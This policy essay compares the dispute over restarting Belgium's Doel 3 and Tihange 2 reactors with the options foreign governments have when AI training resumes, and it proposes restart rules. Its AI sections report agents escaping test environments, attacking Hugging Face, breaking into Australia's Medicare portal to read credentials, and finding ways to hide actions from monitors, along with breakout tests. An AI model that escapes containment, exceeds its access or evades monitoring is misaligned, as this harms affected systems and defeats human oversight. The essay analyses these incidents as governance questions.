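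The concession was not unusual either. In slides for an international review meeting, FANC (2026) lists bilateral agreements with the safety authorities of France, the Netherlands, Luxembourg, Germany, Switzerland, Romania, the United Kingdom and the United States, among others.

Hendricks acknowledged that she had gained little power over Belgium's reactors. Clean Energy Wire, citing the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, quotes her as saying of Belgium's decision to extend the lives of some reactors that "this remains a national issue and there's nothing we can do about it". The article wrongly identified those reactors as Doel 3 and Tihange 2, when they were Tihange 1, Doel 1 and Doel 2.

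### What the Netherlands obtained

AFP reported that Dutch and Luxembourg ministers met Belgian officials in January 2016, a month before Hendricks did. The Dutch environment minister, Melanie Schultz van Haegen, met Jambon during an inspection of the Doel plant. They agreed to improve communication about nuclear safety in both countries, according to Agence Europe's *Belgium seeks to highlight safety of its nuclear facilities* (2016).

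The Dutch government never asked for a halt, but a Dutch minister attended an inspection and the government held regular talks with Belgium. This access was broadly similar to Germany's, so asking for a halt doesn't seem to have gained Germany much more, though Germany's questions went into far more technical detail.

### Warnings and iodine tablets

Belgium had long had a duty to warn its neighbours of a serious accident. FANC's slides list the international convention on early notification, adopted after Chernobyl. It applies when radioactive material may cross a border, so it doesn't cover the smaller incidents that worried people in Aachen. German and Belgian officials formed a working group on disaster protection around nuclear plants, according to the report to the Landtag NRW.

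The neighbours could prepare for an accident without Belgian consent. The Aachen region began offering residents free iodine tablets in September 2017, and that autumn the Dutch government sent tablets to children living up to 100 km from a nuclear plant. The tablets fill the thyroid with ordinary iodine, so it absorbs less of the radioactive iodine that a damaged reactor releases. They don't protect against caesium or other radioactive substances. They work best when people take them shortly before or just after exposure, so their value in Aachen depended on a quick warning from Belgium.

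The iodine tablets were the only measure the neighbours obtained that would have directly reduced the harm from an accident, and the neighbours had to distribute them themselves. The tablets did not make an accident less likely.

### The fuel from Lingen

Germany's only material means of pressure was the fuel that the Lingen plant made for Tihange 2. Opponents of the reactor, including the Aachen region, wanted the German government to stop licensing the exports.

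The German Atomic Energy Act requires officials to grant a licence to export nuclear fuel if the exporter is reliable and nobody will use the fuel in a way that endangers Germany's international nuclear obligations or its "internal or external security". Opponents argued that a reactor with a flawed vessel, 60 km from Aachen, endangered Germany's internal security. The environment ministry read the clause as a protection against misuse, such as diverting fuel to weapons, and saw no legal ground for refusing a licence. The Euratom treaty also bars member states, in principle, from restricting exports of nuclear materials to one another.

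In 2018 Germany's new governing coalition of Christian Democrats and Social Democrats promised to look for a lawful way to stop exports of German fuel to foreign plants whose safety Germany doubted. Germany had not banned these exports by the time the two reactors closed.

The RSK's findings would have made an export ban hard to defend. If the exporter had sued, the government would have had to show a danger that its own advisers had not found.

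A ban might also have achieved little. Lingen's owner, the French company Framatome, also makes fuel in France, and other European firms produce rods for reactors of this type. Electrabel would have needed time to find and license another supplier, so Germany could probably have caused a delay but not a closure. A ban would also have put Germany's access to FANC at risk, because FANC had promised further cooperation only if the Germans were constructive.

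### Two closures on schedule

Operators disconnected Doel 3 from the grid at 21:31 on 23 September 2022 and Tihange 2 at 22:45 on 31 January 2023, according to Electrabel's *Shutdown of Doel 3 and Tihange 2*. The legal deadlines were 1 October and 1 February, so Doel 3 stopped about a week early and Tihange 2 ran until the evening before its deadline. In a 2025 hearing at the Belgian Chamber of Representatives, FANC's director general, Pascale Absil, gave the legal dates and said both reactors were officially and definitively stopped.

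After the second restart, each reactor ran for roughly seven years without its vessel failing. This is weak evidence about the main dispute, because the RSK's doubts concerned severe accidents and neither reactor had one.

### Did the lawsuits prevent an extension?

After the plaintiffs lost in the Brussels court in September 2020, their German lawyers claimed a partial success. The firm, Heuking Kühn Lüer Wojtek, wrote that Tihange 2 would get no extension, "at least in part" because of the legal dispute and the protests. Two of its partners called it "very likely" that legal pressure had contributed.

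The claim has some initial support, because Doel 3 and Tihange 2 are the only Belgian reactors that never got an extension. FANC's slides and World Nuclear News' *Belgian nuclear power plant negotiations extended* (2026) give these dates:

| Reactor | Extension decided | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| Tihange 1 | December 2013 | September 2025 |
| Doel 1 | June 2015 | February 2025 |
| Doel 2 | June 2015 | December 2025 |
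| Doel 3 | None | September 2022 |
| Tihange 2 | None | January 2023 |
| Doel 4 | January 2024 | Running, until 2035 |
| Tihange 3 | January 2024 | Running, until 2035 |

But a 2003 law, passed thirteen years before the first lawsuit, already required Tihange 2 to close in early 2023. The reactor could have run longer only if parliament had changed that law, so the lawyers needed to show that someone had seriously planned to change it and dropped the plan because of the lawsuits. They offered no evidence of this. They also gave the closing date as the end of 2023, eleven months later than the law allowed.

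Neither FANC nor Electrabel had prepared for the reactors to run longer, since the 2015 approval and the calculations behind it covered only forty years of operation. When Schulze visited Brussels in May 2018, Jambon confirmed that Doel 3 would close in 2022 and Tihange 2 in 2023, according to BMU. The Brussels lawsuit was still pending, but the law had fixed those dates long before the suit.

What happened to the other reactors also weakens the case that the lawsuits led to Tihange 2's closure. Both Aachen lawsuits were about Tihange 2, yet Doel 3 closed on schedule too. Belgium extended the life of Tihange 3 by ten years, although it is on the same site as Tihange 2 and so just as close to Aachen.

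Timing is a simpler explanation. The Belgian government reversed its policy in March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, and agreed to negotiate with Engie over running Doel 4 and Tihange 3 for ten more years, according to ABC Color's *Partidos ecologistas belgas se plantean revisar su histórico rechazo a la energía* (2026). Doel 3 was due to close six months later. Electrabel filed the safety studies for the two newer reactors in December 2024 and finished overhauling them in 2025, more than three years after the decision. It could not have prepared Doel 3 in six months, even if the vessel had been sound.

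The flaws were also an obstacle to an extension, which would have required a new safety case for more brittle steel. The government had two newer reactors without this problem. The same flaws had caused the protests, so the protests' effect is hard to separate from that of the steel. Legal pressure may have made extending Tihange 2 even less attractive, but the record does not support calling it "very likely" that this pressure changed the outcome.

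### Belgium turns back to nuclear power

In February 2025 a new Belgian coalition said it wanted Doel 4 and Tihange 3 to run for ten years beyond 2035. In May parliament repealed the phase-out law by a large majority, ending both the closing dates and the ban on new reactors. Germany had relied on this law, though the Belgian parliament could change it at any time. Schulze had wanted to hold Belgium to its promise of no extensions, which Belgium kept for the two flawed reactors but not for Doel 4 and Tihange 3.

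On 30 April 2026 the government and Engie announced talks on a state takeover of all seven reactors, along with their staff, waste and the duty to dismantle the closed plants. They stopped all dismantling immediately, and the state agreed to compensate Engie for dismantling costs already incurred, according to The Brussels Times' *Belgium set to nationalise Engie's nuclear reactors*. FANC would have to approve any transaction. The newspaper cited reports that officials saw Tihange 1 as one of the best candidates for a restart, and that workers had been due to remove important control equipment there within weeks.

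Restarting the closed reactors could cost €3 billion to €4 billion, partly to meet the safety standards introduced after the Fukushima accident, according to a *Le Monde* article cited in *Questions grow in Belgium over plan to nationalize Engie nuclear plants* (Erkul Dayanc, 2026).

Electricity was scarce enough to make restarts attractive. BRF's *Tihange 3 liefert wieder Strom* reported that Doel 4 and Tihange 3 shut down for maintenance in early April 2026 and that Tihange 3 returned only in mid-October. On that account, no Belgian reactor produced power for about six months. The Brussels Times' *Belgian government and Engie miss second deadline for nuclear reactor takeover deal* reported that wholesale electricity averaged €174 per megawatt-hour in October, nearly twice the price the state guarantees the two reactors' owner.

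The Greens, who had voted against the repeal, were also reconsidering their position. Groen, the Flemish party, planned a vote in November 2026 on whether to accept a role for nuclear power. Marie-Colline Leroy, co-president of the French-speaking party Ecolo, said her party's answer was still no "for now", according to ABC Color.

### The samples from the two vessels

On 11 September 2026 *La Libre Belgique* reported that Engie had taken samples from the vessels of Doel 3 and Tihange 2 in the winter of 2024–25. To classify the waste, Engie needed to know how radioactive each part of the vessels was. According to The Brussels Times, *La Libre* also reported that neither reactor could run again without a new vessel, and that no one has ever replaced one.

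FANC confirmed the sampling but not the damage, and its spokeswoman, Ines Venneman, said nobody could yet tell whether the vessels were unusable, according to Aktualnosci.be's *Pobrano próbki ze zbiorników reaktorów Doel 3 i Tihange 2* (2026). Workers had drilled through the casing around the vessel and scraped off particles of steel a few micrometres in size, she said. She added that the samples were needed for an inventory of radioactive material that FANC and the Belgian waste agency had asked Engie for.

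This description is hard to reconcile with a ruined vessel, because a scrape a few micrometres deep would remove less than a ten-thousandth of the 20 cm wall's thickness. Either the sampling went deeper than Venneman suggested, or the damage is elsewhere, perhaps in the casing.

The energy minister, Mathieu Bihet, told a parliamentary committee in September that he doubted the reports of irreparable damage and that a technical study was still under way, according to Business AM's *Minister Bihet zegt dat Doel 3 en Tihange 2 mogelijk toch opnieuw* (2026). His ministry had learned the details of Engie's sampling of the reactor vessels only in mid-June, about six weeks after the state opened talks to buy the two reactors. Engie pointed out that it had taken the samples before the talks began.

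The samples probably can't settle the old argument about embrittlement. Particles of a few micrometres can show which radioactive substances the steel contains, but not how easily it cracks. A standard hammer-test bar measures 10 by 10 by 55 mm, and even the miniature specimens some laboratories use are several millimetres thick. FANC and Engie gave waste as the only reason for the sampling.

A proper test would need a block of steel from one of the core shells, preferably the Doel 3 lower shell, which has the most flaws. Dismantling would make such a block available, and laboratories could check whether the flaws are hydrogen flakes, how brittle the steel around them became and whether they absorbed hydrogen in service. The results would also show whether substitute materials such as VB395 were a good guide to the vessel steel. But the government has a reason not to cut the vessels as long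 as it keeps open the option of a restart.

Even if the vessels were undamaged, a restart would be difficult. Electrabel or its successor would need a new safety case for operation beyond forty years. The neighbours would also have a stronger legal position than in 2015, because a restart would now combine extra years of operation with building work, as at Doel 1 and Doel 2. Belgium would probably have to assess the environmental effects and consult the countries at risk before a restart.

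### Talks with a deadline of 12 December

The government and Engie first aimed for an outline agreement by 1 October 2026, then by 4 November. On 5 November they postponed the deadline to 12 December and acknowledged "significant differences", mainly over the price, according to World Nuclear News. Engie had already disputed estimates that dismantling the reactors would cost nearly €3 billion more than the €8.7 billion set aside. The Brussels Times' *Bart De Wever threatens to force nationalisation of Belgium's nuclear power plants* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Bart De Wever has prepared draft laws for a compulsory takeover if the talks fail.

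On 1 December the decision was still pending, according to *Engie Aktie*, a note for investors. Even with an agreement by 12 December, a final contract would still require years of work. Only two reactors, perhaps three, may qualify to run longer. Doel 4 and Tihange 3 are the obvious candidates, and Tihange 1 is the most likely third.

In May 2026, a month after the takeover talks began, Belgium and the Netherlands agreed to cooperate more closely on nuclear energy, according to Belga's *Belgium and the Netherlands agree closer nuclear cooperation*. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the Dutch want to learn from Belgium's experience of running more reactors and will share what they learn from planning new ones. Luxembourg, by contrast, was still asking Belgium in 2025 to close at-risk plants.

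## What other states could do today if a halted AI activity resumed

OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, halted some training of its most advanced models in 2026 and later restarted it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, postponed training its next one. Both companies made these decisions themselves. A foreign government that objected to a restart would have had no regulator like FANC to question, because no public authority had to approve the restart. Most of the other tools it could have tried apply to products sold on its own territory, not to training done elsewhere.

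### The halts that companies chose

| Halted activity | Stopped | Resumed | Evidence the company gave | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training of models meant for release | Summer 2026 | After two weeks | Description of new safeguards | US told of a related delay; no foreign government named |
| OpenAI's largest planned training run | Summer 2026 | 28 August | Statement that new requirements were in place | None named |
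| OpenAI's frontier training and internal use | 20 September | 1 October | Summary of break-out tests, published 23 October | None named |
| Anthropic's first stage of training for its next model | November | January at the earliest | None yet | None named |

The first two halts followed a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. During a test in July, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out computer tasks by themselves, got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. The largest planned run was still on hold.

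That run was for future versions of a model called Astra. OpenAI's post *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) says that the company restarted the run after setting new safety and security requirements. It mentions stronger isolation, network controls and monitoring, but gives no test results for the training environment. Most of its figures describe how Astra behaves. In one simulated test, an older model without its usual safeguards tried to break into the surrounding infrastructure in 56 percent of attempts, and Astra never did. These figures are useful for judging Astra's release, but they are weak evidence about whether the restarted run was safe.

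The third halt began when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and using them internally, then had teams of agents try to break out. The agents escaped and reached the internet through previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI fixed before restarting. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying the tests found no route that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". There may still be routes that are hard to exploit, or easy to exploit but visible to the monitors.

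OpenAI disclosed the restart 22 days after it happened. A day earlier, the non-profit evaluators METR and Redwood Research had reported weaknesses from a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). FANC, by contrast, published its evaluation and its reviewers' reports about a month before the Belgian reactors returned to service.

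Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The delay was not a response to an incident. The company will extend it if it is not satisfied by January, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). METR has been evaluating Anthropic's models and safety practices under an agreement made in October, but Anthropic still makes the decision to start. In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

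The US government is the only one known to have heard about any of this in advance. A White House official said OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plan to delay Astra's release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

### The halt that a government ordered

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, barring foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic then suspended both models for all users (The Irish Times, *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, 2026). The government cited national security (DiMolfetta, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

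A state with authority over the company can therefore stop an AI activity very quickly. But the order covered access to finished models, not training, and Washington issued it to keep foreigners from using the models. A neighbour worried about the risks of American training would want a different kind of order.

Other governments could ask Washington to act, as Hendricks asked Belgium, but the episode gave them no published test to cite. Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* criticised the controls as having "little to no justification" and said that Emil Michael, vice chair of a White House task force on AI, expected the government to use them again against companies that do not cooperate.

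### A training risk that reached Australia

On 18 June 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI had asked it to research public spending on medicines for skin diseases in the state of Victoria. When the model could not find the figures, it entered non-public parts of the system, ran commands, read internal files and credentials, and saved files there, according to Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*. OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened anyone's medical records.

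OpenAI learned of the Medicare breach in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 12 weeks after it happened, by emailing a publicly listed address. OpenAI had restarted its largest run on 28 August, when Australia did not yet know about the breach and so could not have cited it to object to the restart.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public in late September and raised it at the UN General Assembly. On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026). OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had declined to appear. Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). The company's agents had also obtained data from at least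 four other federal and state government websites.

The harm was small compared with what a burst reactor vessel could do, but the case is close to the Belgian one because Australians bore a risk from an activity abroad that they had neither approved nor bought. Rules about products on sale in Australia would not have covered the model, since OpenAI had not released it.

Australia, like Belgium's neighbours, got better information. Kwon promised to notify affected parties at once, even if the facts were incomplete, and OpenAI reported another intrusion to New South Wales within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*. The Australian government set up a task force and is considering compulsory reporting of AI security incidents, which OpenAI said it would welcome. Under these measures, Australia would learn of the next breach sooner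 but would still have no say over training.

Aachen knew where Tihange was, but a government objecting to an AI activity may not know which company to complain to. Transluce, an American research lab, described attempts by AI agents to hack a Canadian government website. It saw similarities with OpenAI's agents but did not confidently attribute the attempts to the company, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

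### What the European Union can reach

The EU has the strongest legal powers of any outsider. Its AI Act places duties on companies that sell general-purpose models (models that can perform a wide range of tasks) in the EU, wherever the companies are based. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026.

Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand a company's technical documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. If that is not enough, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. It can also do so to investigate a "systemic risk", which is a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Under Article 93 it can tell the company to reduce the risk, restrict sales in the EU or withdraw the model. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide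 annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers go well beyond what Germany had in 2016, when nobody in Belgium had to answer the RSK's questions. The Commission can fine a company that refuses to answer. But only the Commission can use these powers, so a member state would have to persuade it to act, and Australia could not use them.

Whether the Commission's powers under the EU AI Act cover training depends on the model. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, so the Commission could not order a company to stop if it resumed training an entirely new model in California. The Medicare intrusion would probably have fallen outside the Act's main duties, even if the portal had been Dutch or German, unless OpenAI was already selling that model in the EU in some form.

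The law is less clear for models already on sale. Article 55 requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. The Commission could argue that further training of a model Europeans already use is part of its development, and ask what safeguards the company has. The company could answer that it is building a new model, which the Act does not regulate until release. No court has ruled on this question, which matters because OpenAI's largest halted run was for future versions of an existing model.

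The Commission cannot stop the training directly, and even a ban on sales in Europe would let it continue. Under a ban, the company would lose European income and Europeans would lose the product. The threat of a ban could still work, since a company planning to sell a model in Europe has a reason to satisfy the Commission before it finishes training.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

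In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents. The two governments' texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ slightly, with the American text using "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese text using "AI". Both describe the dialogue as an exchange of views, and neither gives either country the right to inspect or stop anything in the other.

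The channel would help most in a case like the Medicare breach. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power network, Beijing might mistake it for a deliberate attack, and a quick call could prevent retaliation. But neither September text defines an incident or specifies who would answer the call. An investment fund founder quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* called these "the real questions". A government would also need to know about an incident before using the channel, and OpenAI took weeks to report the Australian one.

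Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). The agreement covers military use of AI, not AI training by companies. At the same summit, Trump said that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI (Veja, *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*).

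The channel is like the Belgian-German nuclear commission in that each side can ask questions but cannot overrule the other. The commission had access to more information, because its members could visit plants and FANC could hand over calculations. The US government could pass on only what American companies had told it. Other countries, including Australia, are not part of the channel.

### American law and the White House accord

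The United States has authority over OpenAI and Anthropic but has not used it to control training. It has no comprehensive federal AI law, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). An executive order of 2 June set up early government access to the models most capable of cyberattacks. The scheme is voluntary and does not let officials approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

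On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord on AI (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). They promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord could in principle cover training and internal use, since it concerns how a company governs itself. But it is voluntary, and foreign governments did not sign it. The Cato Institute complained that it was unclear which American agency checks whether companies keep such commitments.

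Congress may go further. In September, senators were debating a power to block the release of unsafe models, but they left for the election break without acting, according to CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI*. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, the department would have to show an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The Medicare breach would have fallen far short of that threshold. The draft would also bar every other agency from suspending a model's development or internal use, so a foreign government would have to persuade the Commerce Department first.

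### Courts at home and abroad

FANC had approved the restarts, so Aachen could ask Belgian judges to annul that approval. No American agency approves the restart of a training run, so a foreign plaintiff in the United States would have no decision to challenge. It could sue the company for damage already done, but stopping future training would be much harder, because the plaintiff would have to prove a danger from evidence that the company holds. Aachen and its partners failed to persuade the Brussels court even after FANC had published its experts' reports.

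Australia's own courts have a firmer basis for hearing a case because the computers the model entered were Australian. The Australian government is considering whether the breach broke Australian law. A conviction or fine might deter a company that does business in Australia, but it would come after the harm, and American courts do not generally enforce foreign penalties. An Australian order to stop training in the United States would be even harder to enforce.

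### The two sets of tools compared

| Belgium's neighbours | Nearest tool for AI | Does it reach training abroad? |
|---|---|---|
| Expert questions to FANC | EU demands for information and evaluations | Perhaps, for models sold in the EU |
| Nuclear commission and accident warnings | US-China dialogue and incident channel | As a subject for talks only |
| Review of national reports by other states | Auditors under the White House accord | Possibly, without foreign governments |
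| Consultation on new or changed plants | None | No |
| Suit to annul the restart approval | None, as nobody issues an approval | No |
| Civil suit in Brussels | Suits for damage, in American or domestic courts | Mostly after harm |
| Refusing to export reactor fuel | EU sales ban, or refusing to export chips | Indirectly |
| Iodine tablets | Better protection of domestic computer systems | No |

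The fuel comparison is the least exact. German fuel went into the disputed reactor, whereas a European sales ban would affect only what a company earns from its models. Chips are a closer match to fuel, because training cannot run without them. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but few other countries have anything similar to withhold. The Netherlands does, because it is home to ASML, which makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. But ASML sells to chip manufacturers, so an export ban would slow the building of future data centres and would not stop a run from restarting next week in a data centre that already has its chips.

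Consultation is the largest gap. The Espoo Convention probably did not cover the Belgian restarts, but AI has no equivalent treaty. A country does not have to consult others before a company on its territory starts or restarts a large training run.

People exposed to a risk can protect themselves without anyone's consent, as Aachen did when it gave its residents iodine tablets. Kwon advised Australian organisations to invest more in protecting their websites from AI agents. The advice is sensible, but it came from the company whose agent had got in, and it leaves the people exposed to the risk to pay for their own protection.

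## Restart rules for AI that the Belgian case suggests, and their limits

No treaty specifies how a state should lift a halt on AI training or what it owes states that object. The Belgian case suggests six rules, several of them based on steps that FANC took only in part or too late. Each rule faces a serious objection, and AI differs from reactors in ways that would weaken some of them.

### Settling the proof before the results

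FANC planned to settle Electrabel's method before judging the results, but it saw the main results before it had accepted the method. A rule for AI would require the developer and the regulator to agree in advance which tests to run, who runs them, how many attempts they make and which result keeps the halt in place. The developer could still change the method later if it published the reason and gave the results under both versions. Without both sets of results, outsiders could not easily compare the versions, as with Electrabel's margins of 2013 and 2015.

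The main objection is that a developer who knows the test can train a model to pass it, which Electrabel could not do with its steel. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects companies to put substantial effort into meeting any condition for relaxing a limit, whatever the condition's purpose. The developer should therefore know the type of test and the pass mark, but only the evaluators should know the exact tasks.

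An agreed method does not settle how much proof is enough. FANC and the RSK disagreed about this in 2016, after the reactors had restarted. A treaty should specify in advance what happens when a competent reviewer finds no sign of danger but cannot confirm safety. The regulator must then keep to the agreed standard of proof, which FANC arguably did not do when it asked for certainty in 2013 and accepted likelihood in 2015.

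Nobody can reliably estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe. Finke considers asking an expert council for an estimate, but sees that governments might reject it because they may weigh mass unemployment and loss of control differently from the council, or simply be more or less cautious. The council could instead judge narrower questions that governments choose in advance, such as whether agents can leave their test environment unnoticed. Narrow questions are easier to answer but can miss the risk that matters. FANC's International Review Board looked only at embrittlement, and most of Germany's later doubts concerned other parts of the safety case.

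### Tests that can reopen the decision

The two deferred tests that overturned the first safety case show why such conditions are useful and why some tests should not be postponed. A rule for AI would require the tests most likely to overturn an approval before the restart. For every later test, it would specify which result stops the activity and which official gives the order.

A deferred test may also come too late to prevent harm. Doel 3 and Tihange 2 ran for nine months on a faulty safety case, and Electrabel could still shut them down without harm. But if an AI agent copies itself to outside computers during a training run, or someone steals the model, stopping the run does not undo the damage. Regulators should therefore defer tests only for risks that they could still contain by stopping the system.

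Dario Amodei's proposals for American law would create time for such tests. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), he wants companies to assess risks when they start training a new frontier model, when they start using it internally, and before they release it. A company would also wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and an agency could extend the wait. Authorities could block training or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. These powers would resemble FANC's in 2014, when the reactors stayed off until the regulator was satisfied. Anthropic is voluntarily trying out a 14-day wait.

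### Dissent and reviewers from abroad

FANC's *Doel 3 and Tihange 2 issue International Review Board Final Report* (2015) lists in an appendix ten objections from the board's unnamed dissenting member. FANC acted on the objection about the steel's initial toughness. Another objection was that Electrabel's calculation omitted stresses left in the steel by manufacturing, including the welding of the cladding. The board could not settle this because the load calculations were not part of its review.

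German experts pointed out the same gap in April 2016, and Electrabel's side closed it only in February 2018. If FANC had had to answer every objection in writing before the restart, it could probably have closed the gap more than two years earlier. A rule should therefore require answers to objections as well as publication.

Publishing dissent may make experts less frank, and opponents will quote the objections, as Tweer and Renneberg did. FANC limited the first problem by withholding the dissenting member's name. In AI, an objection may also describe a security weakness that an attacker could use. Reviewers could publish their judgement at once and the technical details after the developer has fixed the weakness.

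The review board's terms of reference also let foreign nuclear authorities and bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency propose members, but left the choice to Belgium. One member, Helmut Schulz, had worked for GRS, Germany's reactor safety organisation. His presence did not prevent the German objections, because he did not represent his government and the board had a narrow brief.

The inquiry into hydrogen worked better because Bogaerts had recommended Peter Scott, the expert whose estimate counted against Bogaerts's hypothesis. A finding against a critic is more convincing when it comes from an expert the critic recommended. States that object to an AI restart should therefore be able to nominate reviewers.

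A hostile state could appoint reviewers who would stall the review or steal secrets. A treaty could limit each state to one or two reviewers, set a deadline and require written reasons. The reviewers could work on the developer's premises and take no data away. These limits would reduce delay but would not stop a determined spy.

### One restart under three procedures

Neighbouring states should have a right to be consulted before a restart, whereas the German experts were consulted only afterwards. The treaty should also say whether neighbours get a veto. Consultation without a veto can become a formality, but a veto lets one state make another bear the losses from a blocked restart.

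Suppose state A halted a training run after an agent escaped from its test environment. A's evaluators then try 300 times to break out of the improved environment, fail every time, and judge the risk acceptable. State B's institute reads the same results and says that it "cannot confirm" that the risk is acceptable.

Both can be right. If each attempt had a 1 percent chance of success, 300 attempts in a row would still fail about one time in twenty:

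0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If the attempts are independent and resemble what agents will do in the real run, the result is good evidence that the chance of an escape is below about 1 percent per attempt. But the run may involve many thousands of agent sessions, and showing with the same confidence that the chance is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 attempts without an escape.

The costs in this example are invented. More tests would take 100 days, cost A $10 million a day and remove the risk. A serious incident would do $20 billion of damage in A and $80 billion elsewhere. A's evaluators put the chance of an incident at 0.1 percent, and B's institute fears that it is 2 percent.

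| Chance of a serious incident | Expected harm in A | Expected harm elsewhere | Total | Cost of more tests, all paid by A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | $20 million | $80 million | $100 million | $1 billion |
| 2 percent | $400 million | $1.6 billion | $2 billion | $1 billion |

If A decides alone and counts only its own losses, it restarts the run on either estimate, because its own expected harm is below the cost of the tests. If B's estimate is right, restarting is a mistake, and people outside A bear four-fifths of the expected harm. If A delays unnecessarily, only A bears the loss. Belgium's neighbours were in B's position.

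Under a foreign veto, B blocks the restart whichever estimate is right, because the tests cost B nothing and any reduction in risk helps it. If A's estimate is right, B makes A spend $1 billion to avoid $100 million of expected harm. If B consents and an incident follows, people in both states are harmed, but both governments had approved the risk.

Under a mandatory joint review, A waits 30 days, at a cost of $300 million, while B's reviewers examine the environment and both institutes publish their reasons. This could settle much of the disagreement, as the exchange of calculations did between FANC and the RSK. But it would not change A's incentives. Even if both institutes agreed on 2 percent, A would still restart, because the remaining 70 days of tests would cost it $700 million, against $400 million of expected harm at home.

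A would wait if it had to pay for damage abroad, because it would face the full $2 billion of expected harm. Joint review therefore needs a liability rule. According to Mynavi News, Amodei wants companies to remain liable for damage caused by carelessness even when they have followed AI regulations. A treaty would have to extend this liability to victims in other countries.

For harms that someone could pay for, the best of these arrangements seems to be joint review with a deadline, a decision by the home state, and liability for damage abroad. The case for a veto grows stronger as the possible harm exceeds what anyone could pay for, since no payment could compensate for a catastrophe that killed millions of people. But the two governments would also be least able to agree on the probability of such a catastrophe.

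### Where the analogy fails

Reactor engineers could start from a code, even if it did not quite fit thousands of flakes, but AI has no such code. Finke calls determining whether progress on safety is sufficient "an open problem", and notes that researchers who try to explain models by their internal workings have no agreed test of success. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI asked developers on 30 November to adopt common thresholds, starting with whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. It suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity is a rough measure of capability, so it is about as useful for judging safety as a reactor's power output is for judging the strength of its vessel.

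Belgian law also limited how long a mistake could last, since each reactor had only about seven years left to run. An AI restart has no such limit, because a finished model can help build a more capable one. Evaluators at METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, partly because of help from AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Approval for one run should therefore lapse when the run ends. Limiting computing power alone would not be enough, since better data and algorithms make models more capable at the same scale.

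German planners could prepare for an accident at Tihange because they could estimate roughly how far its effects would reach, but AI incidents have no such radius. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times. If every state with computers on the internet counts as a neighbour, there are too many for each to name reviewers. A treaty could instead let any state submit questions and have an elected panel choose the reviewers.

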